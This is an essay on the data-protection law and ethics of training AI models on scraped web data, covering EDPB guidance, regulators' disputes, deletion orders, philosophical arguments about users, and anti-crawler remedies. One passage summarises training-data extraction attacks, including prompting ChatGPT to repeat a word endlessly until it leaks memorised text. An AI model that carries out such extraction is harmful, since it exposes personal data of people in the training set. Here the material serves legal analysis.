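Data protection law protects the people a page is about, whoever wrote it. A regulator would have little interest in the gardening club's pruning guide. But the club's contact page lists its committee members' names and phone numbers, and a crawler may copy both pages in one visit.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's main data protection law, applies to personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. An organisation that decides why and how to process such data, known as a controller, needs a legal basis for doing so. Consent is one, but a company that scrapes the web can't ask everyone whose data it collects, so it often relies on another, called legitimate interest. The company must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and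 the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. A company that trains a model on personal data without meeting these conditions or having another legal basis has used the data unlawfully.

### Ireland's question

Many American AI companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, what follows if a developer used personal data unlawfully to build a model, including whether anyone may still run it. The EDPB answered that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion is guidance for regulators and doesn't decide any company's case. It covers only the lack of a legal basis, not other breaches such as failing to tell people about the processing.

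The EDPB's answer depends on two facts, which an organisation can check in order:

1. Can someone still get personal data from the training text out of the model, either by a deliberate attack or by ordinary questions? If the chance is insignificant, the model is anonymous.
2. If the model isn't anonymous, did the organisation running it also build it?

| Is personal data still in the model? | Who runs it? | May they go on using it? |
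|---|---|---|
| Yes | The company that built it | It depends on the case, and the unlawful training can count against the company |
| Yes | Another organisation | It depends on the case, and partly on what the organisation checked |
| No | Either | Yes, as far as the GDPR is concerned |

In the first case, a regulator can order the company to delete the data, and the company can't keep processing that data by running the model. Without such an order, the regulator has to consider whether training the model and running it served separate purposes. If they did, running the model is a separate activity and needs its own legal basis. A company that relies on legitimate interest for this has to treat the unlawful training as a factor against its claim. For example, people who never expected a company to train on their data wouldn't expect a chatbot to process it either.

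In the second case, each controller answers for its own processing, so an organisation that licenses a model isn't automatically responsible for the developer's unlawful processing. But it has to make a reasonable effort to find out whether the developer broke the law. The EDPB expects it to ask where the data came from, whether any of it leaked in a data breach, and whether a regulator or court has ruled against the developer. The greater the risk to the people in the training data, the more thorough the check should be. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must declare that it complies with data protection law. The licensing organisation can cite that declaration, but it isn't conclusive.

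In the third case, no personal data is left in the model, so the GDPR doesn't apply to running it and the unlawful training doesn't affect its use. A regulator can still punish the developer for the training. If users type personal data into the chatbot, the GDPR applies to that data, but the developer's earlier breach doesn't make processing it unlawful.

A developer can't escape data protection law just by calling its model anonymous. It needs evidence, such as records of how it filtered the training text and tests of whether attackers can extract personal data. Anonymity can also lapse. In its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, the EDPB notes that identifying people tends to get easier as techniques improve, and recommends rechecking anonymity periodically.

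### A hospital with an unlawfully trained model

Suppose a private hospital licenses a language model to help its staff draft letters to patients, and runs it on its own computers. A year later, a regulator finds that the developer had no legal basis for training the model on posts from a patients' forum.

The hospital didn't build the model, so it first needs to know whether the model still contains the posts. If a tester types the opening of a forum post and the model completes it with the writer's name and diagnosis, the model isn't anonymous and the hospital is in the second case.

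A regulator would then look at what the hospital did before it signed the contract. A hospital that asked about the training data and searched for rulings against the developer is in a much better position than one that asked nothing. But the hospital can't rely on that check indefinitely, because it now knows about the ruling and has to weigh the interests again. The severity of the breach and the sensitivity of the posts count against the hospital. In its favour, only its staff can use the model, and the developer may have added a filter on names that the hospital can't switch off.

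The hospital could still lose on another point. Health data belongs to a special category that organisations may not process without a specific exemption, on top of a legal basis. The EDPB left these rules out of its opinion, so the hospital can't assume that a favourable weighing of interests is enough. (A public hospital would have a further problem, since public authorities can't rely on legitimate interest for their official tasks.)

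If the regulator orders the developer to erase the data, the developer may have to notify the hospital, which could lose its chatbot at short notice. A contract clause requiring a replacement would help. If the tests had found nothing and the developer's records supported that result, the hospital could have kept using the chatbot. In either case, the hospital needs its own legal basis for putting its patients' details into the chatbot.

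### The Hamburg regulator's answer

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information considered almost the same case in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). It concluded that the developer alone is responsible for unlawful training, and that the unlawful training doesn't affect whether others may use the model. On this view, the hospital could carry on without testing anything.

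The commissioner argues that a language model stores no personal data. Software breaks the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which contains information about a person. On this view, the model records only relationships between tokens during training, for example that "ller" often follows "Mü", which is a fact about German rather than about Mia Müller. The EU's Court of Justice has treated exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but the commissioner thinks that tokens and their relationships differ because they don't relate to a particular person or to something a person owns. Denmark's regulator had reached a similar view, comparing a model to a statistical report.

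The weak point in this argument is that a model works out each probability from all the preceding text, not from pairs of tokens, so its weights can store a fact about one person even though no single token does. Suppose a committee member's phone number has twelve digits, split into four three-digit tokens. A model that had learned only what phone numbers look like would produce the whole number about once in a trillion attempts. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.95 after seeing the member's name will produce it 81% of the time (0.95⁴). That model must have stored the number, much as the Munich court found that ChatGPT had memorised song lyrics.

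Researchers have found that language models can reproduce personal data from their training text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's GPT-2 to reproduce more than 600 passages of its training text, some with people's names and contact details. Some of the passages appeared in only one training document, so even a club's contact page might be reproduced. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat one word for ever. After a while it began to print other text, and they recovered more than 10,000 passages of training data for about $200.

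The Hamburg commissioner knew of both studies and argued that a model may produce a true statement about someone by chance. This is plausible for a common name or a likely birthplace, but not for a twelve-digit number. The commissioner also associated extraction with fine-tuned models, but GPT-2 was not fine-tuned.

The commissioner's main reply is that the Court of Justice counts only means of identification that are lawful and don't take disproportionate effort. Extraction takes expertise, the $200 covered only the queries, and checking the results requires training data that companies rarely publish. But people can recognise their own phone number without seeing the training data, and Carlini's team checked many of its results by searching the web.

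The commissioner adds that breaking through a model's safeguards might be a crime in Germany. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation accept the general assumption that people will obey the law, except where there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't, for instance because people have broken the same prohibition before. A ban in a company's terms of service doesn't count as a legal prohibition. People can also get personal data out of a model without attacking it, for example by asking a chatbot when a head of state was born.

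The EDPB's case-by-case approach fits the evidence better. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information is probably right about most people in the training data, because nobody will ever recover anything about them, but that doesn't justify a rule that no model contains personal data about anyone. The Commissioner also advises organisations to install filters against extraction, while doubting that anything extracted would legally be personal data.

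### Orders to delete a model

Under the EDPB's approach, the breach affects the model only while the data is in it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went further in its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled customers about its use of face recognition and had used their photos to develop face recognition technology. Everalbum had to delete the models developed with those photos, as well as photos it should already have deleted. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, said that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception".

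The FTC had imposed a similar order on Cambridge Analytica in 2019 over data from Facebook users, covering any algorithms derived even partly from that data. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to delete algorithms built with data that its app for children had collected without proper parental consent.

In each case the FTC decided what the company had to delete based on where the material came from. It didn't need to show that anyone could extract a photo from Everalbum's model, because it was concerned with what the company had gained. Once a company has trained a model on photos, it may have little further use for them, so an order to delete only the photos would let it keep nearly everything it gained by breaking the law. A regulator that took this view could order the hospital's supplier to delete its model even if the model was anonymous. Such an order binds the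 company it names, but its effect on a customer with its own copy of the model is less clear.

European regulators can order deletion too. The EDPB says they may fine a developer, make it erase part of its dataset or, where that isn't possible, make it erase the whole dataset or the model. To decide whether an order is proportionate, they must consider the gravity of the breach, the amount of data, the cost, and whether retraining would be enough. Italy's data protection code goes further than the GDPR by barring the use of unlawfully processed data.

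A regulator is unlikely to order the deletion of a leading language model over a few people's data, because the order would have to be proportionate. None of the three American cases involved a language model, and two were settlements, so no court tested the reasoning. One person's details might make up a few dozen of the trillions of tokens a model is trained on. In its new draft guidelines on scraping, the EDPB acknowledges that models can't easily unlearn such details, according to National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), so a regulator might have to choose between requiring a filter and ordering the company to delete or retrain the whole model.

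### Is scraping personal data ever lawful?

All of this assumes that the developer broke the law. In *The Great Scrape* (2024), the American law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue that scraping is fundamentally at odds with privacy law because it violates nearly all of the Fair Information Practice Principles, on which most privacy laws are based. People don't know that scrapers are collecting their data and haven't agreed to it. Scrapers use the data for purposes other than the one people shared it for, and they take as much as they can instead of as little as they need.

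Solove and Hartzog argue that privacy law often protects public information, contrary to the usual defence that the data was already public. For example, a committee member who puts a phone number on a gardening club's website expects a few gardeners to call, but hasn't agreed to have the number in a company's dataset. If they are right, Ireland's question arises for almost every large language model.

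The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes sums up their argument as "AI is wrong because scraping is wrong", and says they consider scraping wrong because it violates privacy. He objects that their definition of scraping, a computer program extracting data from another program's output, would also cover a web browser. He asks whether following a blog is surveillance, and whether he may still keep summaries of what he reads in a database. He doesn't accept "it's bad because we use tools" as a sufficient reason.

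Downes is right that the definition of scraping is too broad to separate good conduct from bad. But Solove and Hartzog's case depends on what the scraper does with information about people, not on the tool, and they accept that some scraping serves the public. The GDPR already exempts purely personal and household activities, which would cover most of Downes's examples. His summary also overstates their argument. Even if all scraping of personal data were wrong, it would take another step to show that using the resulting model is wrong, and the EDPB and the Hamburg commissioner disagree about that step.

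The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a consultation draft, take a middle position. Scraping can be lawful under legitimate interest, even in large volumes, if the developer limits what it collects. The developer should leave out websites that clearly refuse scraping, for example in robots.txt, and filter out details with a recognisable format, such as phone numbers. A developer that trains on a dataset someone else scraped is responsible for how it uses the data, even if it bought the dataset from a broker.

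### What the EU has changed

Proposed amendments would make training easier to justify, but they haven't yet changed the GDPR. The European Commission proposed them in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The part of the package that postpones AI Act deadlines has been in force since July 2026, but the part on the GDPR is still under negotiation. A draft from May 2026 had dropped the Commission's clause on legitimate interest for AI, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, restored a version of the clause in the negotiating position it agreed on 21 October. The European Parliament should settle its own position in February, and only then can it negotiate with the Council, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

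The Council's new Article 88bis would state that companies may process personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, points out that many companies already rely on this basis and would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. The privacy campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), reads the clause as making such processing lawful almost automatically, and says the safeguards the Council added would apply anyway. Cornelißen's reading seems more likely, since the clause refers to the existing rule on legitimate interest, which includes the weighing. Even so, companies would find it easier to defend their training, so Ireland's question would come up less often, though the answer would be the same for a company that failed the weighing test.

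The Council's text probably wouldn't help the developer in the hospital example. It allows sensitive data, such as health information, in training data only if the data is there incidentally, and a company that deliberately collected posts from a patients' forum could hardly call that incidental. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. That last duty makes sense only if a model can contain personal data, which the Hamburg commissioner denies.

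The Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data but added a rule on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Such data would not count as personal for a recipient that can't identify the people behind the codes. A developer could then buy a pseudonymised dataset and train on it outside the GDPR, as long as it couldn't work out who the people were. That may be hard to guarantee. The EDPB warns that models can infer further information about individuals from their training data.

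## Deciding whether the wrong reaches the model and the people who use it

People may have reason not to use a model even if a court leaves it on sale and a regulator finds no personal data in it. Suppose the club member writes the newsletter with a chatbot whose maker wronged the club by ignoring its refusal. Anyone who blames the member needs an argument that connects the company's conduct with hers. Critics have based such arguments on the model itself, the idea of theft, the benefit she gets and the support she gives the company.

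### Taint and blood diamonds

Critics were calling image-recognition programs tainted before ChatGPT existed. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, examined the photo collections researchers use to train such programs. The best known is ImageNet, which has more than 14 million pictures. They listed six collections that include pictures of people and reported that none of the pictures in any of them were gathered with consent. In part of ImageNet they found voyeuristic photographs of women, and they could identify women in the pictures with face-search services.

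They compared models trained on such pictures with blood diamonds, which armed groups sell to pay for wars, and with carvings made from poached ivory. In their view, the moral problem passes from a "tainted" dataset to everything people build with it. They deliberately chose a harmless-looking example, art made with image generators. Set out as an argument, the comparison has three steps:

1. A company gathered its training data wrongly.
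2. Anything made from wrongly gathered material inherits the wrong.
3. So the model inherits the wrong, and so does whatever people make with the model.

Prabhu and Birhane give the comparison one paragraph and don't defend its second step, which is the doubtful one. The usual reason to refuse a blood diamond is that the money buys more weapons. Suppose a woman wears a diamond ring that her grandmother bought during a war that ended decades ago. She may feel uneasy, but she isn't paying anyone, and it's hard to say whom she wrongs. If the objection to the diamond ends when the payments end, it was an objection to paying, and the same would be true of an objection to using a chatbot.

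Prabhu and Birhane were also less strict in practice than the comparison suggests. To audit ImageNet, they used models that other researchers had trained on it. They recommended removing the offending pictures, replacing them with ones whose subjects had agreed and been paid, and publishing audits, but they did not call for scrapping every model.

Medicine has argued about the same question for longer. Prabhu and Birhane begin their paper with the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which helped to establish informed consent after the Nazi doctors' experiments. The code did not cover the use of results already obtained through abuse. In the 1980s some hypothermia researchers wanted to use measurements from the Dachau concentration camp, where doctors had put prisoners in freezing water and many had died. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency refused to use data from Nazi experiments with the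 poison gas phosgene, after some of its own scientists protested.

Henry Beecher, an American anaesthetist who exposed unethical studies in 1966, thought journals should not publish improperly obtained data, even if medicine lost something valuable. He compared this to courts excluding evidence that the police obtained illegally. Opponents reply that discarding the data does nothing for the victims and might lead to more deaths. That reply became much weaker in the Dachau case in 1990, when the surgeon Robert Berger showed that the hypothermia work was too badly done to rely on.

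Copying a pruning guide is trivial beside these crimes, but the debate helps to separate the reasons for refusing tainted material. Beecher's rule was meant to discourage future abuse. It came too late to discourage the Nazi doctors, but it suits AI companies better because they are still crawling the web. The gardening club can also say what should happen to the results, unlike the people who died at Dachau. And the club member can write the newsletter herself, whereas a doctor might have no other data on freezing patients.

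Apart from deterrence and the payments, the remaining reason not to use the model seems to be respect for the people wronged. If the club's committee asks members not to use that chatbot for club business, the member has a reason to comply, even though doing so doesn't change the model's weights. If the committee said it didn't mind, she would no longer have that reason. So taint is better understood as a claim the club has on people than as a property of the model.

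### Does the theft lie in the taking or in the product?

Artists who protest against image generators often call them theft. Trystan Goetze (2024) concludes in *AI Art is Theft* that they mean theft of labour. It can't literally be a heist, because the artists still have their pictures. Nor is it mainly plagiarism, because image generators only occasionally reproduce a training picture, and people also imitate living artists' styles. Goetze quotes a digital artist who compared AI companies to people whose robots harvest a farmer's wheat and deliver it to bakers. However good the bread is, the farmer can say that "you stole a portion of my income without consent".

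Goetze builds the argument on the theory of property of John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher:

1. People own themselves, so they own their labour.
2. Someone who works on materials that are free for everyone mixes labour with them and comes to own the result. An artist's materials include ideas, stories and techniques.
3. Developers took artists' works without permission and made models from them.
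4. So the developers had no right to use the works, just as a thief who bakes a cake with stolen grain has no right to the cake.

If this is right, Goetze says, it covers ChatGPT as well as image generators, and any other model built on work taken without consent.

The main objection is that if learning from a work without permission is theft, most art is theft, because painters learn by studying other people's paintings. Another is that the artist, unlike the farmer who lost the grain, has lost nothing.

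Goetze replies that theft doesn't require a loss, only the use of what belongs to someone else in a way that breaks the accepted terms for sharing it. Artists who post their work expect other artists to learn from it, much as people on Facebook expect their friends to read their posts. Until recently, few artists knew that companies were collecting pictures in bulk to train models. Because this wasn't an accepted practice, the companies needed permission.

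This reply has a weak point, because practices change. Most people who post online now know that AI companies may copy what they post. If knowing were enough, companies could make scraping legitimate by doing it for long enough. Goetze therefore needs "accepted" to mean more than "expected", and that seems reasonable. People in some cities expect thieves to take an unlocked bicycle, but they haven't agreed to it. The gardening club's case is simpler still, because the club disallowed the crawler in its robots.txt file.

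Another of Goetze's replies is that AI works so much faster than people that it suffocates the competition. Artists lose income while large companies gain, and royalties would not fix this. This complaint is about the product, since a generator trained entirely on licensed pictures would compete with artists just as hard. Yet Goetze also says that an older type of image generator, trained on pictures that were in the public domain or used with their creators' permission, would avoid the faults at issue. These claims are consistent only if the theft lies in the taking and the loss of work is a separate wrong, caused by use, that permission doesn't cure.

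If the theft is the taking itself, it was over before the club member opened the chatbot. People who buy stolen goods do wrong partly because they keep something the owner could have back, and partly because they make stealing profitable. The club still has its guide, so only the second reason could apply to her. The theft argument shows that the company did wrong, but to show that she does too, a critic also has to explain how she benefits from the theft or supports it.

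On the problem of human learning, James McIntyre argued in 2026 that website owners may ban AI crawlers for the same reason that galleries may ban photography. Bozenhard replies in a *Philosophy & Technology* commentary, *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (2026), that this protects the site's owner but not necessarily the creator. A gardening club can ban crawlers from its own site, but an illustrator who depends on Instagram cannot, and Instagram's owner, Meta, trains its own models on public posts going back to 2007.

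Bozenhard proposes a different distinction. People are answerable for how they use others' work. Critics can praise James Joyce for what he did with Homer, and they can blame a plagiarist. An AI system can't give reasons for what it took or deserve blame for it, so a right to restrict AI training need not restrict human learning. The obvious objection is that the developers can give reasons and take blame. Bozenhard considers this in the case of objectionable training data and replies that responsibility might then be spread too widely among too many people. That isn't convincing where a few people decided to ignore a refusal. He also leaves open what property right would follow. His distinction therefore explains how a rule could treat people and machines differently, but it doesn't show that training takes something the creator owns. (He doesn't discuss Goetze's argument, which relies on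 the terms of sharing instead.)

### Benefiting from someone else's wrong

The club member gets a better chatbot because the company took what it wanted from the web. The political theorist Daniel Butt argues in *On Benefiting from Injustice* that people can owe something to the victims of a wrong they had no part in, simply because they gained from it.

Butt imagines an island where four people each farm a quarter of the land and need 200 kilos of a crop a year to live. One works very hard and grows 700 kilos, while the other three grow 200 each. One of these three secretly diverts the underground river to increase her own harvest, but she gets the engineering wrong. Her land and one neighbour's dry out, and the other neighbour, who knows nothing about it, harvests 400 kilos. The culprit kills herself. The neighbour with no crop will die unless someone gives her 200 kilos. The hard worker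 has the most to spare, but Butt thinks most people would look first to the neighbour with the windfall.

His argument goes like this:

1. Someone who condemns an injustice is committed to wanting its effects undone.
2. Someone who keeps a gain that came from an injustice, while the victim bears the loss, leaves its effects in place.
3. So if the wrongdoer can't or won't compensate the victim, those who gained should do so, up to the amount they gained.

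The philosopher Robert Fullinwider had objected with an example in which an enemy of his neighbour swaps a note, so that a building crew the neighbour has already paid resurfaces Fullinwider's drive instead. He says that paying the neighbour would be generous, but that he has no duty to do it. Butt replies that this sounds right only because paying the full cost would be unfair. If the work cost £500 but Fullinwider would happily have paid £200 for it, he can hand over £200 and be no worse off.

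Applied to the club member, this requires an estimate of what she gained from the wrong, which is less than everything she gets from the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot is worth $50 a month to her and costs $20, so she is $30 ahead. What she owes depends on what the company should have done instead. These figures are invented:

| What the company should have done | Worth to her | Price | How far ahead she would be | Her gain from the wrong |
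|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out pages whose owners refused | $48 | $20 | $28 | $2 |
| Paid for licences | $50 | $25 | $25 | $5 |
| Used only openly licensed text | $30 | $20 | $10 | $20 |

If the company's only wrong was ignoring refusals, she probably gained very little, since leaving out pages whose owners had refused scraping made hardly any difference to the small models that Fan and colleagues tested. She gained much more if the company should have asked everyone. Either way, her subscription doesn't repay the people the company wronged, because the money goes to the company.

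Even these amounts are upper limits, because Butt generally expects the wrongdoer to pay first, and a beneficiary has nothing to repair if nobody suffered a loss. The club might have lost an afternoon's service and some hours of a volunteer's time. The member can't trace every site in the training data, but she could give a few dollars a month to sites like those that crawlers overload, or pay for publications she now reads through summaries.

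So on Butt's account she owes repair but needn't abstain. Cancelling the subscription would end her gain without reducing the club's loss. Abstaining might not free her of the duty to repair either, because people who never use a chatbot also benefit when others do, for instance when a programmer uses one to fix software they rely on. Butt accepts that injustice can benefit so many people that individual repair becomes impractical, and sees this as a reason for public compensation schemes.

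Unlike the neighbour on the island, who did not choose her extra 200 kilos, the club member opens the chatbot every month knowing how its maker behaved. This puts her in a worse position. Even Fullinwider allowed that someone who knowingly and willingly benefits from a wrong may have to bear some of the cost. Butt adds that a beneficiary who does nothing, when it is clear that nobody else will help, becomes a wrongdoer too.

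Other philosophers think Butt asks too much. *The Normative Implications of Benefiting from Injustice* (2014) holds that people have a strong duty to give up the benefits of injustice only under further conditions, and Barry and Wiens (2014) argue that in some situations it is implausible to require anything of beneficiaries. In *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable*, a later defence of the principle, Butt accepts that its supporters still have to explain when it applies. The law of unjust enrichment contains a similar idea, but Butt doubts that courts could enforce his principle widely. Only the beneficiary knows whether he values what he received, such as a new drive, so people would have to judge honestly for themselves what they had gained.

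### Two critics who separate the models from the companies

In *Large Language Models and Scraping*, on Wellesley College's computer science site, Peter Mawhorter makes his case with a story. A professor supervises a student who is building a scraper to feed an AI model. The scraper ignores robots.txt, never pauses between requests and copies a whole wiki every hour, including its edit histories. When the professor explains how to fix this, the student says there is no need, because his father works for Google and can supply unlimited internet addresses to get around any ban. The student finishes the project alone, and the result is quite impressive. Six months later he asks for a letter of recommendation, and the professor refuses.

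Mawhorter thinks the big AI companies are like that student. He points to a 500-billion-word collection of public-domain text to show that they could have gathered their data considerately, but they chose not to. So he considers it bad to use ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Copilot or Claude. He says this is not an objection to language models in general.

His claim that all the big vendors scrape like this, including Meta, Amazon, Google and OpenAI, is too broad. The declared training crawlers of Meta, Amazon and OpenAI all obeyed robots.txt in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Site operators give better support to his complaint about frequent crawling of resource-intensive pages. The comparison with the letter is also questionable, because a professor who writes one vouches for the student's character, while someone who uses a chatbot doesn't vouch for anyone. The professor could refuse the letter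 and still find the student's program useful. The comparison works better for a college that buys a chatbot for all its students, because that is a public endorsement.

William Bowman, who runs a computing research lab at the University of British Columbia, reaches a different conclusion in *Against Vibes Part 2*. He starts from the principle that people must not cause harm they can avoid, even for a large benefit, and asks whether the usual complaints about generative models make it wrong for an individual to use one. He thinks the complaints about electricity, copyright and lost jobs do not, because the harm is doubtful or isn't the individual user's doing. Poor-quality output can do harm, but he blames the person who chose to use it, and sees this as a reason to use the models carefully, not for everyone to avoid them. He accepts only the argument that the AI industry takes power from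 workers and uses it harmfully, and that people ought not to add to that power.

Bowman doesn't conclude from this that nobody should use the models. He thinks investors and debt keep the industry going, and that a subscription contributes next to nothing or even costs the company money. In his view, uncritical praise and pushing the tools into workplaces help the industry more. He largely refuses to pay for the models and has spent about $10 on experiments. He does use the professional models he gets free through his university, and he has "no qualms" about models that run on his own machine. He also uses countermeasures against AI companies, though he doesn't know whether they work.

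His claim about money is doubtful. Investors fund AI companies because they expect customers, so the number of users matters even when each one loses the company money. He concedes a similar point in a note he added later, where he calls it "a pretty compelling argument" that usage figures may attract more investment. If so, using the free version isn't as harmless as he first suggested.

Mawhorter and Bowman both distinguish the models from the companies. They agree that the companies behave badly and that a person can use some language models without doing anything wrong, but they disagree about whether merely using a big company's service is wrong. They also object to different conduct. Bowman never discusses crawlers knocking wikis offline, so his dismissal of the copyright argument doesn't answer a site operator's complaint about that.

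In *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*, the philosopher Mark Budolfson raises a general worry about blaming customers for what companies do. He points out that oil companies routinely do serious wrong and that nearly everything in the shops travels by lorry, so if any link to a wrongdoer made a purchase wrong, people could buy almost nothing. He suggests that the more essential the harm is to the act, the stronger the reason not to buy.

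Mawhorter stresses that abusive scraping was unnecessary, which makes the companies more blameworthy. But on Budolfson's view, the less necessary the harm is to running a chatbot, the weaker the reason for customers to stay away. Both can be right, because Mawhorter is judging the companies and Budolfson their customers. If nobody could build a leading model without taking pages whose owners had refused scraping, the companies would have a better excuse, but their customers would have a stronger reason to stay away.

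### Does one person's use make a difference?

The club member may reply that the company would crawl just as much without her. Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, discusses this kind of excuse for people who judge an act by its results. His main example is buying a chicken from a factory farm. The butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25, so most customers don't affect the order. But a customer can't know how many others will buy that day. She has a 1 in 25 chance of belonging to a total that triggers another crate, and the crate holds 25 chickens. On average, her purchase causes one more chicken to suffer. (What matters is the day's total and not her place in the queue. If 67 people buy, the butcher orders two crates with or without any one of them, but if 75 buy, any one of them could have prevented the third.)

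Now suppose an AI company pays for one more crawl of the web for every 100,000 extra annual subscriptions, and each crawl costs websites $400,000 in bandwidth and staff time. The expected cost of the club member's subscription is:

1/100,000 × $400,000 = $4

The $4 is the chance that her subscription triggers a crawl, multiplied by the damage that crawl would do. It would be a mistake to calculate it by dividing the cost of all crawling among all subscribers. Kagan rejects such shares because belonging to a group that does harm doesn't show that one member's act changed anything.

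If these numbers were right, the member couldn't say that her use made no difference, but they wouldn't show that she should cancel. Kagan assumes that a chicken suffers more than the diner enjoys the meal, whereas the chatbot leaves the member $30 a month, or $360 a year, better off. Someone who adds up gains and losses would object to her subscription only if each crawl cost websites more than $36 million. The club would still have a complaint, because it pays part of the cost and gets none of the gain, but she could keep the subscription and repair $4 worth of damage.

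Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, disputes the 1 in 25 figure. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if he sold over 18,000. A customer who knows this also knows that one more sale has almost no chance of reaching that threshold. Budolfson thinks real supply chains have similar slack at every stage. If the AI company had 10 million subscribers and would add a crawl only at 12 million, the member's chance of triggering the extra crawl might be one in a billion, and the expected cost would then be $0.0004.

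He also points out an odd consequence of judging customers only by results. If factory farms raised and wasted so many animals that no customer affected the number, their worse conduct would clear their customers of blame. In the same way, if an AI company copied the whole web every week regardless of demand, its users would be blameless. Anyone who finds that absurd must think that something besides making a difference matters, such as benefiting from the wrong or being associated with it.

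Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, accept that Kagan's simple fraction is wrong in general but defend his conclusion. They cite an estimate that if people bought a million more chickens, farms would raise about 760,000 more, which couldn't happen if each purchase had almost no effect. A shopper also can't know national sales closely enough to be sure that a threshold is far away. Using plausible figures for that uncertainty, they calculate that buying one chicken causes farms to raise at least 0.68 of a chicken on average.

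Their argument would justify the $4 only with a comparable figure for crawling, and nobody has published one. If a million more subscribers led to ten more crawls, the average effect would match the example. If they led to no more crawls, because a company can serve any number of users from one copy of the web, the average effect would be zero. Retrieval is different because a single question can send a fetcher to a site within seconds.

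Budolfson thinks the slack also weakens the charge of complicity, because a purchase that never affects the farm doesn't benefit the farmer either. That argument doesn't carry over well to chatbots, because a subscriber usually pays the AI company directly, while a shopper's money passes through a supermarket and a wholesaler. The subscriber's money therefore reaches the company even if it has no effect on the next crawl.

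### Four users

| User | Gains from the wrongful taking? | Support for the company responsible | What she has reason to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber to a big company's chatbot | Yes | Money and usage figures | Repair, and switch if a good enough alternative exists |
| Free user of the same chatbot | Yes | Usage figures, and perhaps advertising income | Repair, with a weaker reason to switch |
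| Someone running a downloaded model offline | Yes, if its maker took work wrongly | At most one more download | Repair |
| User of a model trained on permitted data | Little or nothing | None, if its maker really had permission | Nothing on account of the scraping |

All the arguments that concern users apply to the paying subscriber, though none shows that she must cancel. The less she would lose by leaving, the stronger her reason to leave. Someone who uses a chatbot only to tidy up newsletters would lose little by moving to a model with cleaner training data, while a programmer who depends on a leading model would lose a lot. Mawhorter would want both to leave. A subscriber who stays can at least avoid promoting the company, as Bowman thinks promotion helps it more than her money does.

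A free user may gain as much from the scraping as a subscriber does, so on Butt's account she may owe just as much repair, even if her use costs the industry money. Bowman counts that cost as a small bonus of his own free use.

Someone who runs a downloaded model offline puts no load on any site and gives the company almost nothing. If the company has since closed down, she can be sure that her use won't encourage another crawl. Kagan accepts that a shopper who knew for certain that her purchase would not affect the butcher's order would have no reason based on consequences to avoid buying. The model's user still benefits, though, and she may still owe respect to the people whose work went into it. Bowman sees nothing wrong with local models, and Mawhorter objects only to services that large companies host. Goetze would still say that the company built the model by theft. That criticism applies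 to the company, and the user can answer for her own part by making amends for what she gained.

Goetze's charge of theft doesn't apply to someone who uses a model trained on permitted data, though the complaint that AI drives artists out of work does. Such a user should also check who gave the permission. Prabhu and Birhane describe a "Creative Commons fallacy", in which developers treat a Creative Commons licence, a widely used kind of open licence, as consent to everything, when it covers only copyright. They cite a schoolgirl whose photograph, shared under one of these licences, ended up on a Virgin Mobile billboard. If the gardening club put an open licence on its photographs of the summer show, the photographer would have agreed to let others copy them, but the people in the pictures would not have agreed to anything.

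## Choosing a remedy and aiming it at the right place

The gardening club's options depend on what went wrong. If a crawler took its site offline, the club can change its own server settings the same afternoon. But those settings won't bring back members who now ask a chatbot when to prune. Google, OpenAI or a regulator would have to change that.

### Limits, blocklists and puzzles

Most available tools target data collection. The table shows who has to act for each one and how an operator would know it isn't working.

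| Remedy | Who has to act | What it leaves untouched | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request limits | Site operator | Crawlers that use many addresses | Load stays high, though no address exceeds the limit |
| Blocklists | Site operator or hosting company | Disguised crawlers and copies already taken | Named crawlers disappear from the log, but total traffic doesn't fall |
| Puzzles such as Anubis | Site operator | Crawlers that can run a browser's code | More visitors pass the puzzle, but readership doesn't grow |
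| Charging per crawl | Hosting company and AI company | Lost readers and unidentified crawlers | Crawlers leave without paying |
| Machine-readable terms | Site operator and AI company | Anyone who ignores them | The log shows visits that the terms forbid |

A request limit makes the server return an error to any internet address whose requests exceed a threshold. If the club allowed each address one request every two seconds, it would stop a single machine that sends ten a second. But a crawler could rent 3,000 household connections and request one page through each every five minutes. No address would come near the limit, and the server would still receive ten requests a second. The club could instead cap catalogue searches at three a second across all addresses. That would keep the rest of the site running, but readers would have to compete with the bots for searches.

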